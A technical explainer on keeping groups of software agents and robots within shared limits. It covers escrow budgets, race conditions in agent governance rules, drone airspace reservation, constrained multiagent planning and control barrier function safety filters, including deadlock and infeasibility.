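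Escrow methods, which O'Neil introduced in 1986 for a single database, set an amount aside while a transaction is in progress. This helps when the final cost is unknown. A software agent might set aside $2 from a shared budget before calling a paid service, spend $0.70 and return $1.30. Bailis and colleagues describe how the idea extends to several sites. For example, five servers that share a $100 balance can each pay out $20 without coordinating, and request more when they run low.

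### The race between checking and acting

Suppose the robots have no coordinator but can all read the meter on the circuit. Three robots each read a total of 28 kW, calculate that 2 kW more makes 30 kW, and start charging at 2 kW. The total reaches 34 kW. Each robot did the sum correctly, but its reading was out of date by the time it acted.

The simplest solution is to make the check and the claim a single step. A coordinator that handles one request at a time adds 2 kW to its record when it approves the first robot, before the robot starts charging. The record then shows 30 kW, so the coordinator refuses the other two robots.

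A version number has the same effect without a queue. Each robot reads "28 kW, version 17" from a shared record and asks to add 2 kW only if the version is still 17. The first request succeeds and changes the version to 18. The other two requests fail, and those robots have to read the record again.

If the robots can only read a meter, the operator has to keep part of the cap in reserve. Let B be the cap and R the reserve. Let τ be the longest possible delay between the moment a reading is taken and the moment the robot's extra draw begins. A robot may add u kilowatts only if

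reading + u ≤ B − R.

During the delay, the other robots may have added power that the reading does not include. Let G be the most they can add in any period of length τ. The total after the robot acts is then at most reading + u + G, which is at most B − R + G. This stays within B as long as R ≥ G, so the smallest safe reserve is G.

If each of n robots adds at most u at a time and waits at least τ before adding more, the other robots can add up to (n − 1)u during a delay of τ. For three robots that add 2 kW each under a 30 kW limit, the reserve is 4 kW, so a robot may start only if it reads a total of 24 kW or less. If all three read 24 kW at once and start, the total reaches exactly 30 kW.

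For ten robots, the reserve is 18 kW and the highest permitted reading is 10 kW. If the robots start one after another, their total draw would stop rising at 12 kW, because the next robot would read 12 kW and have to wait. This can be worse than fixed shares, which let the ten robots draw a total of 30 kW whenever they all need it.

Gradual changes need a much smaller reserve. If each robot raises its draw by at most 0.5 kW a second and acts on readings no more than 0.2 seconds old, all ten together can add only 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 kW before a newer reading reaches them, so a reserve of 1 kW is enough. A reserve calculated this way is unsafe if the delay can exceed the assumed limit, so each reading needs a time stamp, and a robot must not raise its draw based on a reading older than that limit.

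### Collective rules in Microsoft's toolkit

Software agents can have the same problem. The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) released as open-source software in April, checks agents' actions against written rules. Microsoft's *Tutorial 49* explains how to write rules for a whole group. A rule can:

- count actions, such as transfers of money;
- add up a number attached to each action, such as the amount transferred;
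- find the largest of those numbers;
- count how many different agents have acted.

Each rule covers a sliding window, such as the last 60 seconds, so agents cannot send a double burst when a counter resets. In "deny" mode, the toolkit blocks any action that breaks the rule. In "alert" mode, it allows the action but logs a violation, which can help a firm learn what normal activity looks like before it sets a cap. A third mode, "throttle", currently works the same way as "deny".

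The tutorial's diagram shows the toolkit checking an action, letting it run and only then recording it. Suppose the cap is three transfers a minute and two are on record. If three agents each request a transfer at the same moment, each check may find two on record and allow another, for a total of five. This can happen unless another component handles the requests one at a time.

A limit can also miss long actions. The tutorial describes one rule as allowing only two agents to write to a database at the same time, but the rule counts agents with a write recorded in the last 30 seconds. If the toolkit records a write only when it ends, ten agents could each be partway through a five-minute write and the rule would count none of them.

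The tutorial's sample code uses a different order, and its results contradict each other. Under a rule described as allowing three transfers a minute, the code records two transfers, checking after each one, and both checks pass. A third agent then asks to make a transfer, and the toolkit refuses. Two transfers are on record at both the second check and the third agent's request, so a rule based only on that count could not allow one and refuse the other. The refusal also contradicts the stated limit of three.

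*Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) gives another example, in which three agents report 40, 35 and 30 calls to outside services against a shared cap of 100 a minute. The rule takes effect after the third report, when the total is already 105, so it can slow down later calls but cannot undo the extra five. To prevent them, the toolkit would have to add the third agent's planned 30 calls to the 75 on record before that agent started.

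Siddique describes the code in his post as illustrative and not ready for production, and Microsoft may have changed the toolkit since. A firm relying on a collective rule should test the version it has installed. Under a cap of three, it can send four transfers one after another and check that only the fourth fails. It can then send ten at once and count how many go through. If more than three do, the toolkit is not checking the cap and recording the transfer in a single step.

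A collective cap also doesn't prevent one agent from using the whole allowance or flooding a shared job queue with requests. Siddique describes cost controls that address the first problem by combining a monthly cap for the organisation with a daily budget for each agent and a limit on each task.

### Reserving airspace before flight

Drone traffic services apply the same idea to space. Before a drone takes off, they reserve a volume of air for a period of time. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, covers U-space, the areas that member states designate for managed drone traffic. An operator there needs authorisation from a service provider before each flight. The provider checks that the flight does not overlap in both space and time with one already authorised. It gives priority to police, medical and rescue flights, and handles requests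 of equal priority in the order they arrive.

The United States had no general rule of this kind in force in early December 2026, but the proposed Part 108 would rely on similar services to keep planned flights apart.

When several companies provide these services in the same area, the race between checking and acting can occur. Two providers could each find a corridor free and authorise flights that overlap. ASTM International's standard F3548-21 prevents this by giving each planned flight on the shared index a version number that changes whenever the plan changes. To file a new flight, a provider must submit the current version numbers of all the plans that might conflict with it. If another provider has just added or changed such a plan, the numbers no longer match, and the index rejects the filing.

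Reservations also waste space, because a drone occupies only a small part of its corridor at any moment. A drone flying at 20 m/s takes 100 seconds to cover a 2 km corridor. With a margin of 10 seconds at each end, it reserves the whole corridor for 120 seconds. If the operator divides the corridor into four sections of 500 m, the drone needs each one for only 45 seconds, including the same margins. The total reservation, measured as distance multiplied by time, falls from 240 to 90 kilometre-seconds. But with these shorter reservations, a drone that runs more than 10 seconds late may be in a section already reserved for another flight.

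### Planning ahead and setting a price

A group that knows its tasks in advance can plan how to use a shared resource before it starts work. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways to do this. In a Markov decision process, a model of decisions under uncertainty, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the previous state and the action. The agents in the surveyed problems are independent except that they share a limited resource.

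Let cᵢ(t) be the amount that member i uses at step t. The survey distinguishes two kinds of limit:

- An instantaneous limit applies at each step: c₁(t) + … + cₙ(t) ≤ L for every t.
- A budget applies to the whole period: the sum of cᵢ(t) over all members and all steps is at most L.

A budget works for limiting spending but not for limiting the load on an electrical circuit. For example, a budget of 240 kWh over eight hours averages 30 kW, but it would also permit 60 kW for four hours. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses this kind of budget, capping a single cost for the whole team of agents over each episode (one run of the task).

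The planner can give each member a share in advance, or the members can settle their shares as they go. For a hard limit, shares set in advance have to cover each member's worst case. If the limit only has to hold on average, the planner can base the shares on average needs instead. Ten robots that each need 6 kW half the time, independently of each other, would meet an average limit of 30 kW, but they would draw 36 kW or more about 38 per cent of the time. De Nijs and colleagues note that a brief overload may do no harm to some power equipment, which is damaged only if it stays hot for long.

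They also describe combined methods, in which the group plans in advance and adjusts the plan during the work. The plan can be less cautious because the later adjustments enforce the limit. In *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (de Nijs and Stuckey, 2020), the group makes a new plan only when the risk of breaking the limit becomes too high. This can take less computing and give better results than simpler replanning, while still keeping the group within the limit.

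The best joint plan soon becomes too difficult to find, because each new member multiplies the number of joint states. If each of ten robots has 20 possible battery levels, the group has about ten trillion joint states. According to *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), exact methods work for only a few dozen agents.

A common way to simplify the problem is Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the cap with a price that each member takes into account while planning alone. Suppose five of the ten robots are busy. When a robot is drawing p kilowatts, a little more power is worth 8 − p per kilowatt to the operator if the robot is busy and 4 − p if it is not. At a price of λ per kilowatt, each robot raises its draw until a little more power is worth only λ per kilowatt. Busy robots draw 8 − λ and the others draw 4 − λ, so the total is 60 − 10λ.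 At a price of 3, the total is exactly 30 kW: each busy robot gets 5 kW and each of the others gets 1 kW. The total benefit is 155, compared with 135 if every robot gets 3 kW.

The planner can find this price by trial. It starts at 0 and raises the price by 0.05 for every kilowatt of demand above the cap. Total demand is 60 kW at first, then 45, 37.5 and 33.75. It approaches 30 kW but stays above it, so the robots must not charge at these levels during the search. Either the planner has to wait until the price has nearly settled and then reduce the demands slightly to fit the cap, or a coordinator has to refuse the excess.

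Some demands have no suitable price. If ten identical robots each need either 4 kW or nothing, all ten request power when the price is low enough, for a total of 40 kW, and none do when it is higher. The circuit can supply only seven of them, so the planner has to choose which seven.

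## Keeping moving robots inside the limit

When a coordinator refuses a robot's request for power, the robot doesn't start charging. A moving robot can't obey a refusal as quickly, because it needs time and distance to slow down. A limit on where robots may go therefore has to restrict their speeds before they reach it.

A safety filter sits between a robot's planner and its motors, and changes each planned action only as much as needed to stay within the limit. The planner can be any program, including one that nobody has checked for safety.

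### From a minimum distance to a speed limit

Suppose two robots at positions x₁ and x₂ must stay at least a distance D apart. Define

h = |x₁ − x₂|² − D².

This is positive when the robots are more than D apart, zero when they are exactly D apart, and negative when they are too close. A control barrier function is a function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set and that a filter uses to work out which actions are allowed.

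Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, derive the filter for robots that take velocity commands directly. If the commands are u₁ and u₂, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = 2(x₁ − x₂)·(u₁ − u₂).

The dot product picks out motion along the line between the robots, so circling each other leaves h unchanged. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

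where γ is a positive number called the gain. The robots may approach each other, but the closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall. If the condition always holds, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

If two robots are 1.0 m apart, with a minimum distance of 0.5 m and a gain of 1, then h = 1.0² − 0.5² = 0.75. If the distance d between them shrinks at speed c, dh/dt is −2dc, which here is −2c. The condition becomes −2c ≥ −0.75, so the closing speed may be at most 0.375 m/s. If the robots share this equally, each may approach at up to 0.1875 m/s.

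At other distances, the highest closing speed is γ(d² − D²)/(2d):

| Distance | h | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 3.75 | 0.94 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.75 | 0.375 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.11 | 0.09 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the gain doubles all these speeds. Robots with a low gain slow down gradually from far away, while those with a high gain brake hard near the limit (Etchu, Origane and Kurabayashi, 2023, *Asymmetric Design of Control Barrier Function for Multiagent Autonomous Robotic Systems*). The braking they need grows with the square of the gain. Two robots 1.0 m apart and closing at the highest permitted speed must slow at 0.23 m/s² with a gain of 1 and 3.75 m/s² with a gain of 4.

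### Changing the plan as little as possible

Many sets of velocities may meet the condition, and the filter chooses the one closest to the plan. If ûᵢ is the velocity that the planner wants for robot i, the filter solves

minimise |u₁ − û₁|² + … + |uₙ − ûₙ|²

subject to −2(xᵢ − xⱼ)·(uᵢ − uⱼ) ≤ γhᵢⱼ for every pair of robots i and j,

with similar conditions for walls and top speeds. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a sum of squares to minimise and conditions that are linear in the unknowns. Standard software solves small ones in milliseconds, so the filter can repeat the calculation many times a second.

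Suppose the planner sets robot 1 to approach at 0.4 m/s and robot 2 at 0.1 m/s. Their closing speed would be 0.5 m/s, which is 0.125 m/s over the limit of 0.375 m/s. The filter makes the smallest correction by subtracting half the excess from each speed, leaving 0.3375 and 0.0375 m/s. If the planner had set 0.2 and 0.1 m/s, the filter would have changed nothing.

As long as the robots start at safe distances, standing still meets every pair's condition, so the program always has a solution. If the robots cannot stop immediately, the program can become infeasible.

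### One program for the group, or one on each robot

A central filter solves a single program for everyone. It needs a computer that receives all the positions and sends out all the velocities. Alternatively, each robot can run its own filter and choose only its own velocity. The robots then divide each pair's condition in half, and robot i ensures that

−2(xᵢ − xⱼ)·uᵢ ≤ γhᵢⱼ/2.

Robot j does the same with the signs reversed. Adding the two halves gives the original condition, so the pair is safe even though neither robot has the other's plan.

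This split can slow robots more than necessary. In the example above, robot 1 must slow from 0.4 to 0.1875 m/s, although robot 2 uses only 0.1 m/s of its own half. They approach each other at 0.2875 m/s, when 0.375 m/s would be safe, because one robot can't use what another leaves over, as with fixed shares of a charging circuit.

Ten robots form 45 pairs and 100 robots form 4,950, but most of those pairs are too far apart to matter. If no robot can exceed 0.2 m/s, two robots can't approach each other faster than 0.4 m/s. With a gain of 1 and a minimum distance of 0.5 m, the condition allows that speed at 1.05 m or more, so a filter can ignore every robot beyond that distance without changing the result.

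Only so many robots fit into the space that remains. Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016), in *The Robotarium*, calculate that a small robot with a minimum distance of 8 cm can have at most 26 others within 20 cm. Its program then has two unknowns and at most 26 pair conditions, however large the swarm. They measured how long each kind of filter takes:

| Robots | Pairs | One program for the group | One program per robot |
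|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 5.6 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 40 | 780 | 11.6 ms | 3.5 ms |
| 100 | 4,950 | 78.0 ms | 5.4 ms |

For 100 robots, the central filter could update about 13 times a second and the individual filters 185 times. The time for each individual filter is the total a 3.6 GHz desktop computer took to solve all the programs, divided by the number of robots. The robots' own 160 MHz chips would have taken longer.

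### Tests on the Robotarium

The Robotarium is a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology where outside researchers can upload programs to run on a group of small wheeled robots. A carelessly written or malicious program could wreck the robots, so the laboratory's server passes the program's commands through a central safety filter.

In the first report, from April 2016, four robots swapped places while the filter updated about 20 times a second. By September, ten robots were doing the same with more than 30 updates a second. The filter also worked with programs its designers had not written. A team from the University of Texas at Dallas sent a program for moving robots into a hexagon, and a team from the University of Illinois sent one for gathering them at a point. Both programs treated robots as points and had no collision avoidance, so they needed the filter to run safely on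 real robots.

The conditions were easy, since the robots weighed 60 g and moved at up to 0.1 m/s in an arena of 130 by 90 cm, where an overhead camera tracked them. The figures for 100 robots measure only computing time. Users could also switch the filter off if their program scored well enough in 50 simulated runs, and Pickem and colleagues allowed minor collisions in that score.

### Robots that brake and turn differently

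A heavier robot can't change its velocity at once, so its filter has to command acceleration. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, build the braking distance into the barrier. If two robots can brake at a₁ and a₂, they need a distance of c²/(2(a₁ + a₂)) to bring a closing speed of c down to zero. They can therefore still stop in time if

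c ≤ √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)).

Suppose a loaded robot can brake at 0.25 m/s² and an empty one at 0.75 m/s². If they are 1.0 m apart and must stay at least 0.5 m apart, their closing speed can be at most 1.0 m/s. At that speed, both must brake as hard as they can. Splitting the braking equally would require 0.5 m/s² from each, which the loaded robot can't deliver. Splitting it in proportion to braking ability requires 0.25 m/s² from the loaded robot and 0.75 m/s² from the empty one, which both can deliver.

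Wang and colleagues give three ways to make a proportional split, which differ in what each robot must know. In all three, a robot uses its own acceleration limit and measures its neighbour's relative position and velocity.

| What the pair divides | Also needs its own velocity | Needs the neighbour's acceleration limit |
|---|---|---|
| The rate at which h may fall | Yes | Yes |
| Everything in the condition except the commands | No | Yes |
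| A mixture of the two | Yes | No, the robot can estimate it |

The mixture suits simple robots that cannot recognise each other's type or exchange messages. A robot using it estimates a neighbour's abilities from how that neighbour moves.

Robots differ in the directions they can move as well as in how they brake. A car-like robot can't move sideways, so it may be unable to help avoid a collision with a neighbour that approaches from the side. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each robot can do in the direction that would separate the pair, and divide the work of avoiding a collision accordingly. Their filter handles acceleration by defining a second function, ψ = dh/dt + λ₁h, and requiring dψ/dt ≥ −λ₂ψ, where λ₁ and λ₂ are gains. Since ψ includes the closing speed,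 its rate of change depends on acceleration, which the filter controls.

Etchu and colleagues instead split the work according to the robots' speeds, so that others can take over some of it from a robot that is hemmed in. They tested this method on up to 30 simulated robots and five real ones, each of a different type. The robots completed more of their tasks and broke the minimum distance less often than with the comparison methods. The better split made infeasible programs rarer but did not eliminate them.

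### Negotiating, selecting and broadcasting

A fixed split can't adjust when one robot temporarily needs more help. *Collaborative Safe Formation Control for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Leung and Paré, 2023) describes a method in which neighbouring robots negotiate instead. Each robot first works out the safest action it could take by itself. If that isn't enough to keep it safe, perhaps because the formation is pulling it towards an obstacle, it asks its neighbours to rule out actions that would endanger it. The neighbours work out how much of the request they can accept and reply with adjustments. This repeats until the restrictions stop changing, and each robot then chooses the remaining action closest to its plan.

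In a simulation, three robots used this method to cross a field of obstacles, moving as if joined by springs, with one leading. The safety proof requires that the rounds of negotiation end and leave every robot at least one action. Butler and colleagues warn that the rounds may not settle if requests conflict, as they can among many obstacles. They also leave message delays to future work, and a robot travelling at 1 m/s covers 20 cm during a 0.2-second negotiation.

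Another design keeps the filters on the robots but lets a central computer choose which conditions they apply. *Barriers on the EDGE* (Sankaranarayanan, Seisa and colleagues, 2024) calls this computer the Watcher. It tracks all the robots and sends each one the conditions for neighbours within 1 m. Each robot needs a link only to the Watcher, so by the paper's count, 50 drones and 50 ground robots need 100 links, compared with 9,900 if every robot communicates with every other. The filters keep running if a message from the Watcher is briefly delayed or lost.

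The team tested the design by landing three drones on three moving ground robots. The ground robots had to stay 0.8 m apart, so their conditions took effect only 0.2 m before the limit. That was workable at their speed of about 0.1 m/s, but faster robots would need a larger radius. Some ground robots still briefly came closer than 0.8 m because the filter used a simplified model of how wheeled robots move. The team had included an extra margin in the 0.8 m to allow for this.

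Some robots are too small to receive individual commands, and an operator can only send the same signal to all of them. In November 2026, Jang, Ceron and Xiao (2026), in *Per-Agent-Safe Navigation of Globally Driven Robot Collectives via Affine Field Design*, described a controller that steers such a group on a plane with just three numbers. In their model, robots attract each other from a distance and repel each other up close. The strength of a robot's attraction depends on a coupling, which the controller sets through a field:

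coupling at position x = s₀ + g·(x − μ).

Here μ is the group's centre, s₀ is a single number, and g is a slope, whose direction and steepness take two numbers to specify. Raising s₀ strengthens every robot's attraction to the others, so the group contracts. The slope g moves the group. If s₀ is 0.3 and the coupling rises by 0.1 per unit to the right, a robot one unit right of the centre has a coupling of 0.4, and a robot one unit left has 0.2. The right-hand robot is pulled left more strongly than the left-hand robot is pulled right, so the whole group moves left.

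A single quadratic program chooses the three numbers, however many robots there are. Its conditions require each robot to stay clear of the walls, keep its coupling within a permitted range, and stay within a certain distance of the centre. For 400 robots, the controller broadcasts three numbers instead of the 800 that individual commands would take.

A group of robots must be able to control its size to get through a narrow corridor. Robots near the left wall have to move right and robots near the right wall have to move left, so they can't all share the same velocity. In simulations with 50 robots, the group passed through corridors at least 1.68 units wide without touching the walls. Between 1.62 and 1.67 units, it could enter but had too little control left to reach the far end, and at 1.60 or less it stalled. Jang and colleagues had predicted a minimum width of 1.636 before running the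 test. In a three-dimensional maze, an earlier method that changed the group's size on a fixed schedule hit the walls and floor tens to more than a hundred times per run, while the new controller had no collisions.

However, the program doesn't constrain the distance between robots and relies on their repulsion to keep them apart. The model also treats robots as points, and above about 117 robots it predicts a spacing smaller than a robot. Nobody has yet tried the controller on real robots, and Jang and colleagues say it is unverified whether a physical field would set the couplings as the model assumes.

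### Keeping the whole group connected

The barrier condition also works for a limit on the whole group, as long as the limit can be written as a smooth function of the robots' positions. To cap a group's spread σ at 5 m, a designer can use h = 25 − σ². Capping the number of robots in a zone is harder, because that number changes in whole steps. To cap it at five, a coordinator can give entry permits to at most five robots, while every robot without a permit runs a filter that treats the edge of the zone as a wall.

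Staying in contact is the limit of this kind that researchers have studied most. As explained earlier, a network is connected exactly when λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its graph Laplacian, is positive. Capelli and Sabattini (2020), in *Connectivity Maintenance*, therefore use

h = λ₂ − ε,

where ε is a small margin. Since λ₂ would jump if links simply switched on and off, they give each link a weight that falls smoothly to zero as the robots reach the limit of their radio range.

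The filter also has to calculate how each movement affects λ₂. Let v be the eigenvector that belongs to λ₂, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. If the weight of the link between robots i and j falls by a small amount δ, λ₂ falls by about δ(vᵢ − vⱼ)². For four robots in a line with equal weights, (vᵢ − vⱼ)² is 0.293 for the middle link and 0.146 for each end link. Stretching the middle link slightly therefore lowers λ₂ about twice as much as stretching an end link by the same amount, because losing the middle link would cut the group in half.

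If each of the three links has a weight of 0.5, λ₂ is 0.293. With ε at 0.1 and a gain of 1, λ₂ may fall by at most 0.193 per second. If a link's weight drops by 0.1 for every 10 cm it stretches, the middle link may stretch at up to 0.66 m/s, or an end link at up to 1.32 m/s, while the other two stay the same length.

A simpler method is to preserve every link that exists at the start. Each pair of robots can do this by itself, using h = R² − d², where R is the radio range and d is the distance between them. But the group then can't rearrange itself, for example to get through a narrow passage. Capelli and Sabattini compared the two methods in a simulation in which four robots spread out to cover an area. Both methods kept the group connected, and the filter based on λ₂ gave better coverage. That filter also kept groups of 4 and 40 robots connected when their planner's commands would have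 scattered them.

Their filter runs on a central computer. Their proof that it always has a solution assumes that robots can move at any speed and that λ₂ never equals the next eigenvalue. A symmetrical group can violate the second assumption. In a ring of four robots with equal link weights, both eigenvalues are 2, and more than one v fits. One choice of v makes λ₂ depend only on links 1–2 and 3–4, and another only on links 2–3 and 4–1. A tiny movement can switch the filter from one to the other, so its commands may jump back and forth. *Nonsmooth Control Barrier Function Design of Continuous Constraints for Network Connectivity Maintenance* (Capelli, Sabattini and colleagues, 2021) adds conditions that cover all the possible choices and proves that the commands then change smoothly. It includes a test on four wheeled robots. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the barrier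 condition from single numbers to whole matrices and includes a connectivity test on quadrotor drones.

The largest of these hardware tests, reported in *Distributed Model Predictive Control with Connectivity-based Contracts* (2026), used seven car-like robots that repeatedly planned a short way ahead, with added conditions to keep the network connected. The group split without these conditions, but λ₂ never fell below 0.198 when they were used. They increased the typical computing time by less than a millisecond, from 2.26 to 3.04 ms.

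### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs apply to robots that know exactly where they are and do exactly what the filter commands. Real robots make errors in both, so a designer has to measure those errors and add a safety margin.

**Accurate positions.** If each robot's position may be off by 5 cm, two robots that appear to be 0.6 m apart may be only 0.5 m apart. The designer can allow for this by raising D from 0.5 to 0.6 m, which lowers the highest closing speed allowed at 1.0 m from 0.375 to 0.32 m/s. A 0.2-second delay in position data has a similar effect, overstating the distance by 7.5 cm at a closing speed of 0.375 m/s. Most of the experiments described here used overhead cameras or motion-capture systems, so they provide little evidence about robots that must find their own position in a warehouse.

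**Known dynamics.** In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) use a filter that sends velocity commands to walking robots. They state that the filter's safety guarantee covers the whole robot only if its lower-level controller follows those commands accurately. A robot that slips on a wet floor isn't following them accurately, so the guarantee no longer covers it.

**Enough braking force.** The two robots in the example may close at 1.0 m/s because together they brake at 1.0 m/s². If worn tyres halve their braking, they need 1.0 m to stop, which is the whole distance between their centres. The filter in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether robots can stop in time. Before they act, it simulates one step of the planned action followed by full braking. If any pair would come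 too close before stopping, the filter blends the plan with braking and uses the largest share of the plan that passes. If no blend passes, the robots brake. In a test with five types of robot, an ordinary barrier filter let robots come closer than the minimum distance, and adding this check prevented it. The check still depends on a correct figure for each robot's braking.

**Fast updates.** The barrier condition is about every instant, but a filter works in steps. If two robots hold their velocities for t seconds, h becomes

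h + 2t(x₁ − x₂)·(u₁ − u₂) + t²|u₁ − u₂|².

The condition ensures that the middle term is at least −γht, and the last term can't be negative, so h stays at or above (1 − γt) times its value at the last update. For robots that follow velocity commands perfectly, the minimum distance therefore holds if the filter updates at least γ times a second. A gain of 20, for example, requires 20 updates a second. For a maximum distance, the last term is subtracted, so the robots can drift slightly past the limit between updates and need a margin. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out the margin for their controller.

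The guarantee also depends on every robot running the filter. *Can I join you?* (2026) describes a group of humanoid robots in which a person steers one and the filter can correct only the others. That filter also holds each command between updates, and the paper calls it a safety intervention without claiming that it guarantees freedom from collisions. If a neighbour without a filter is 1.0 m away and approaching at 0.3 m/s, a robot can't rely on it to slow to 0.1875 m/s. The robot then has to limit its own approach speed to 0.075 m/s to keep their combined approach speed within 0.375 m/s.

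## When limits conflict: no permitted move, and deadlock

Suppose five robots have stopped in a cluster at the end of a warehouse aisle, and some of them are touching. Each runs a safety filter. An operator watching from a distance can't tell which of three failures has occurred:

- The limits are infeasible, meaning that no joint action satisfies all of them at once.
- The robots are in deadlock. Each one obeys its limits, and none can make progress.
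- The filter's program finds a solution at every step, but the robots still touch.

Engineers can tell these failures apart if the logs record the program's status, the planned and filtered commands, the distances between robots, and the slack (the amount by which the program relaxes a limit to find a solution).

| Failure | Program status | Commands | Distance between robots | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
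| Infeasible limits | Failed | From a fallback, such as full braking | May still be above the minimum | None |
| Deadlock | Solved | Planner commands movement, filter commands none | At or above the minimum | Zero |
| Contact despite a solution | Solved | Robots often still moving | Below the minimum | Usually above zero |

If robots are too close and the slack is zero, the likely cause is a wrong position reading or a robot that did not follow its command.

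### Two robots head-on in a corridor

Two robots drive towards each other in a corridor too narrow for them to pass. They start 1.0 m apart, must stay at least 0.5 m apart, and each plans to drive at 0.3 m/s. With a gain of 1, the barrier condition from the previous section slows them as they approach. After five seconds they are 0.505 m apart and closing at 0.005 m/s. Neither can get past the other, so they remain nearly still at about that distance until something intervenes.

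On an open floor, a small sideways offset would let the robots slide around each other, because the filter restricts only motion along the line between them. Robots that meet exactly head-on have no sideways motion, and in a corridor the walls prevent it. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) compares the deadlock to a balance of forces, in which the pull towards a robot's goal equals the push from its neighbours. It also shows that deadlocked robots are at least the safety distance apart, so a monitor that checks only distances will not detect the deadlock. The stopped robots can still do harm, for example by blocking a fire exit.

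*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) gives a test for deadlock that an operator can run on the logs. A robot is in deadlock if its speed and the filter's command are both zero, the planner's command is not zero, and the robot is not at its goal. A robot that briefly gives way to another can meet the same conditions, so an alarm should wait until they have lasted for, say, five seconds.

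### Three robots with no common velocity

Standing still is always a permitted move for robots that can stop at once, unless something else rules it out, such as a neighbour that moves independently, as *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) points out.

Suppose robot 2 stands between robots 1 and 3, with 0.6 m on each side. The outer two run another company's software, have no filter, and each approach robot 2 at 0.3 m/s. The minimum distance is again 0.5 m and the gain is 1, so each pair may close at only 0.092 m/s. Robot 2 must move right at 0.208 m/s or more to satisfy the limit with robot 1, and left at least as fast to satisfy the limit with robot 3. It could easily meet either limit alone, but no velocity meets both. Moving sideways doesn't help, because it changes neither closing speed.

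A standard program reports only that it has failed. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, calculate a number that also helps to explain the failure. They give each condition a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and compare what the weighted conditions demand with the most that the motors can supply. The feasibility reserve M is the smallest result over all possible weights:

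M = minimum of (weighted sum of the bₖ + motor supply).

Here bₖ is the slack in condition k before the robots with filters act. It is negative if they must act to satisfy the condition. The limits are feasible exactly when M is at least zero. For robot 2, each bₖ is 0.11γ − 0.36, where γ is the gain. With equal weights, the required movements to the left and right cancel, so the motor supply is zero. At a gain of 1, M is therefore −0.25.

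Stronger motors would not help, because the supply would still be zero. Raising the gain to 4 makes M equal to 0.08, so the program has a solution again. But if robot 2 then stands still, the program fails again 0.065 seconds later, when the robot's neighbours are 2 cm closer. Sah and Keshavan warn that their calculation covers only the present moment.

They also use it to divide the work of avoiding collisions so that the smallest reserve of any robot is as large as possible. In simulations, this cut the share of infeasible steps from about 50 per cent to 6.2 per cent, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160. The calculation can also identify which interaction to relax, and relaxing it restored feasibility in 94 per cent of 52 infeasible cases.

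Conflicts become more common as groups grow. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) distinguishes limits that conflict with each other from limits that conflict only with what the motors can do, and shows that the potential for the first kind of conflict rises with the number of drones. Kim and colleagues designed a filter for robots with different abilities that commands full braking when its program fails. In their simulations, the average number of violations per trial rose from 0.1 with 10 robots to 1.2 with 20 and 5.1 with 30.

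### More robots than the floor can hold

Some groups are too large to meet a spacing limit, however the robots move. Suppose robots' centres must stay at least 1 m apart on a floor of 100 m². In the densest arrangement, each robot has six neighbours exactly 1 m away and takes up √3/2 m², or about 0.87 m², so about 115 robots fit, ignoring the edges.

On a floor this small, the edges somewhat affect how many robots fit. If centres may lie on the boundary of a 10 m square, 126 robots fit at least 1 m apart, in twelve rows that alternate between 11 and 10 robots. Even so, no controller can keep 150 robots 1 m apart there.

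The minimum distance strongly affects how many robots fit. The arena in *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* holds at most 137 robots when they must stay 7 cm apart. It would hold 188 at 6 cm and 68 at 10 cm. At these maximums, the robots have almost no room to move, so a useful group has to be smaller.

### Six ways to write one limit

The same paper, from October 2026, compares six ways to write a minimum distance of 7 cm. The robots are 6 cm long, 3 cm wide and driven by vibration. In the simulation, each robot plans two seconds ahead, ten times a second, using the planned paths of up to five neighbours. The swarm follows a moving light for 15 minutes. The team ran each version ten times with 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 125 and 137 robots, and changed only the safety conditions.

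A hard distance condition requires h ≥ 0 at every planned position, where h is again the squared distance minus the squared minimum distance. A hard rate condition limits how much h may shrink in one step. The soft versions add slack ξ and a penalty that grows with ξ, and the soft distance condition is h + ξ ≥ 0.

| Safety conditions | Feasible, 25 robots | Computing time, 25 robots | Contacts, 25 robots | Contacts, 100 robots |
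|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard distance | 89.7% | 2.79 ms | 67 | 90,608 |
| Hard rate | 92.4% | 2.70 ms | 58 | 99,704 |
| Soft distance | 100% | 3.11 ms | 5 | 116,979 |
| Soft distance and rate | 100% | 3.77 ms | 2 | 49,251 |
| Soft distance, and rate at a point ahead | 100% | 3.74 ms | 1 | 36,505 |
| Soft distance, and rate over two steps | 100% | 3.78 ms | 2 | 40,628 |

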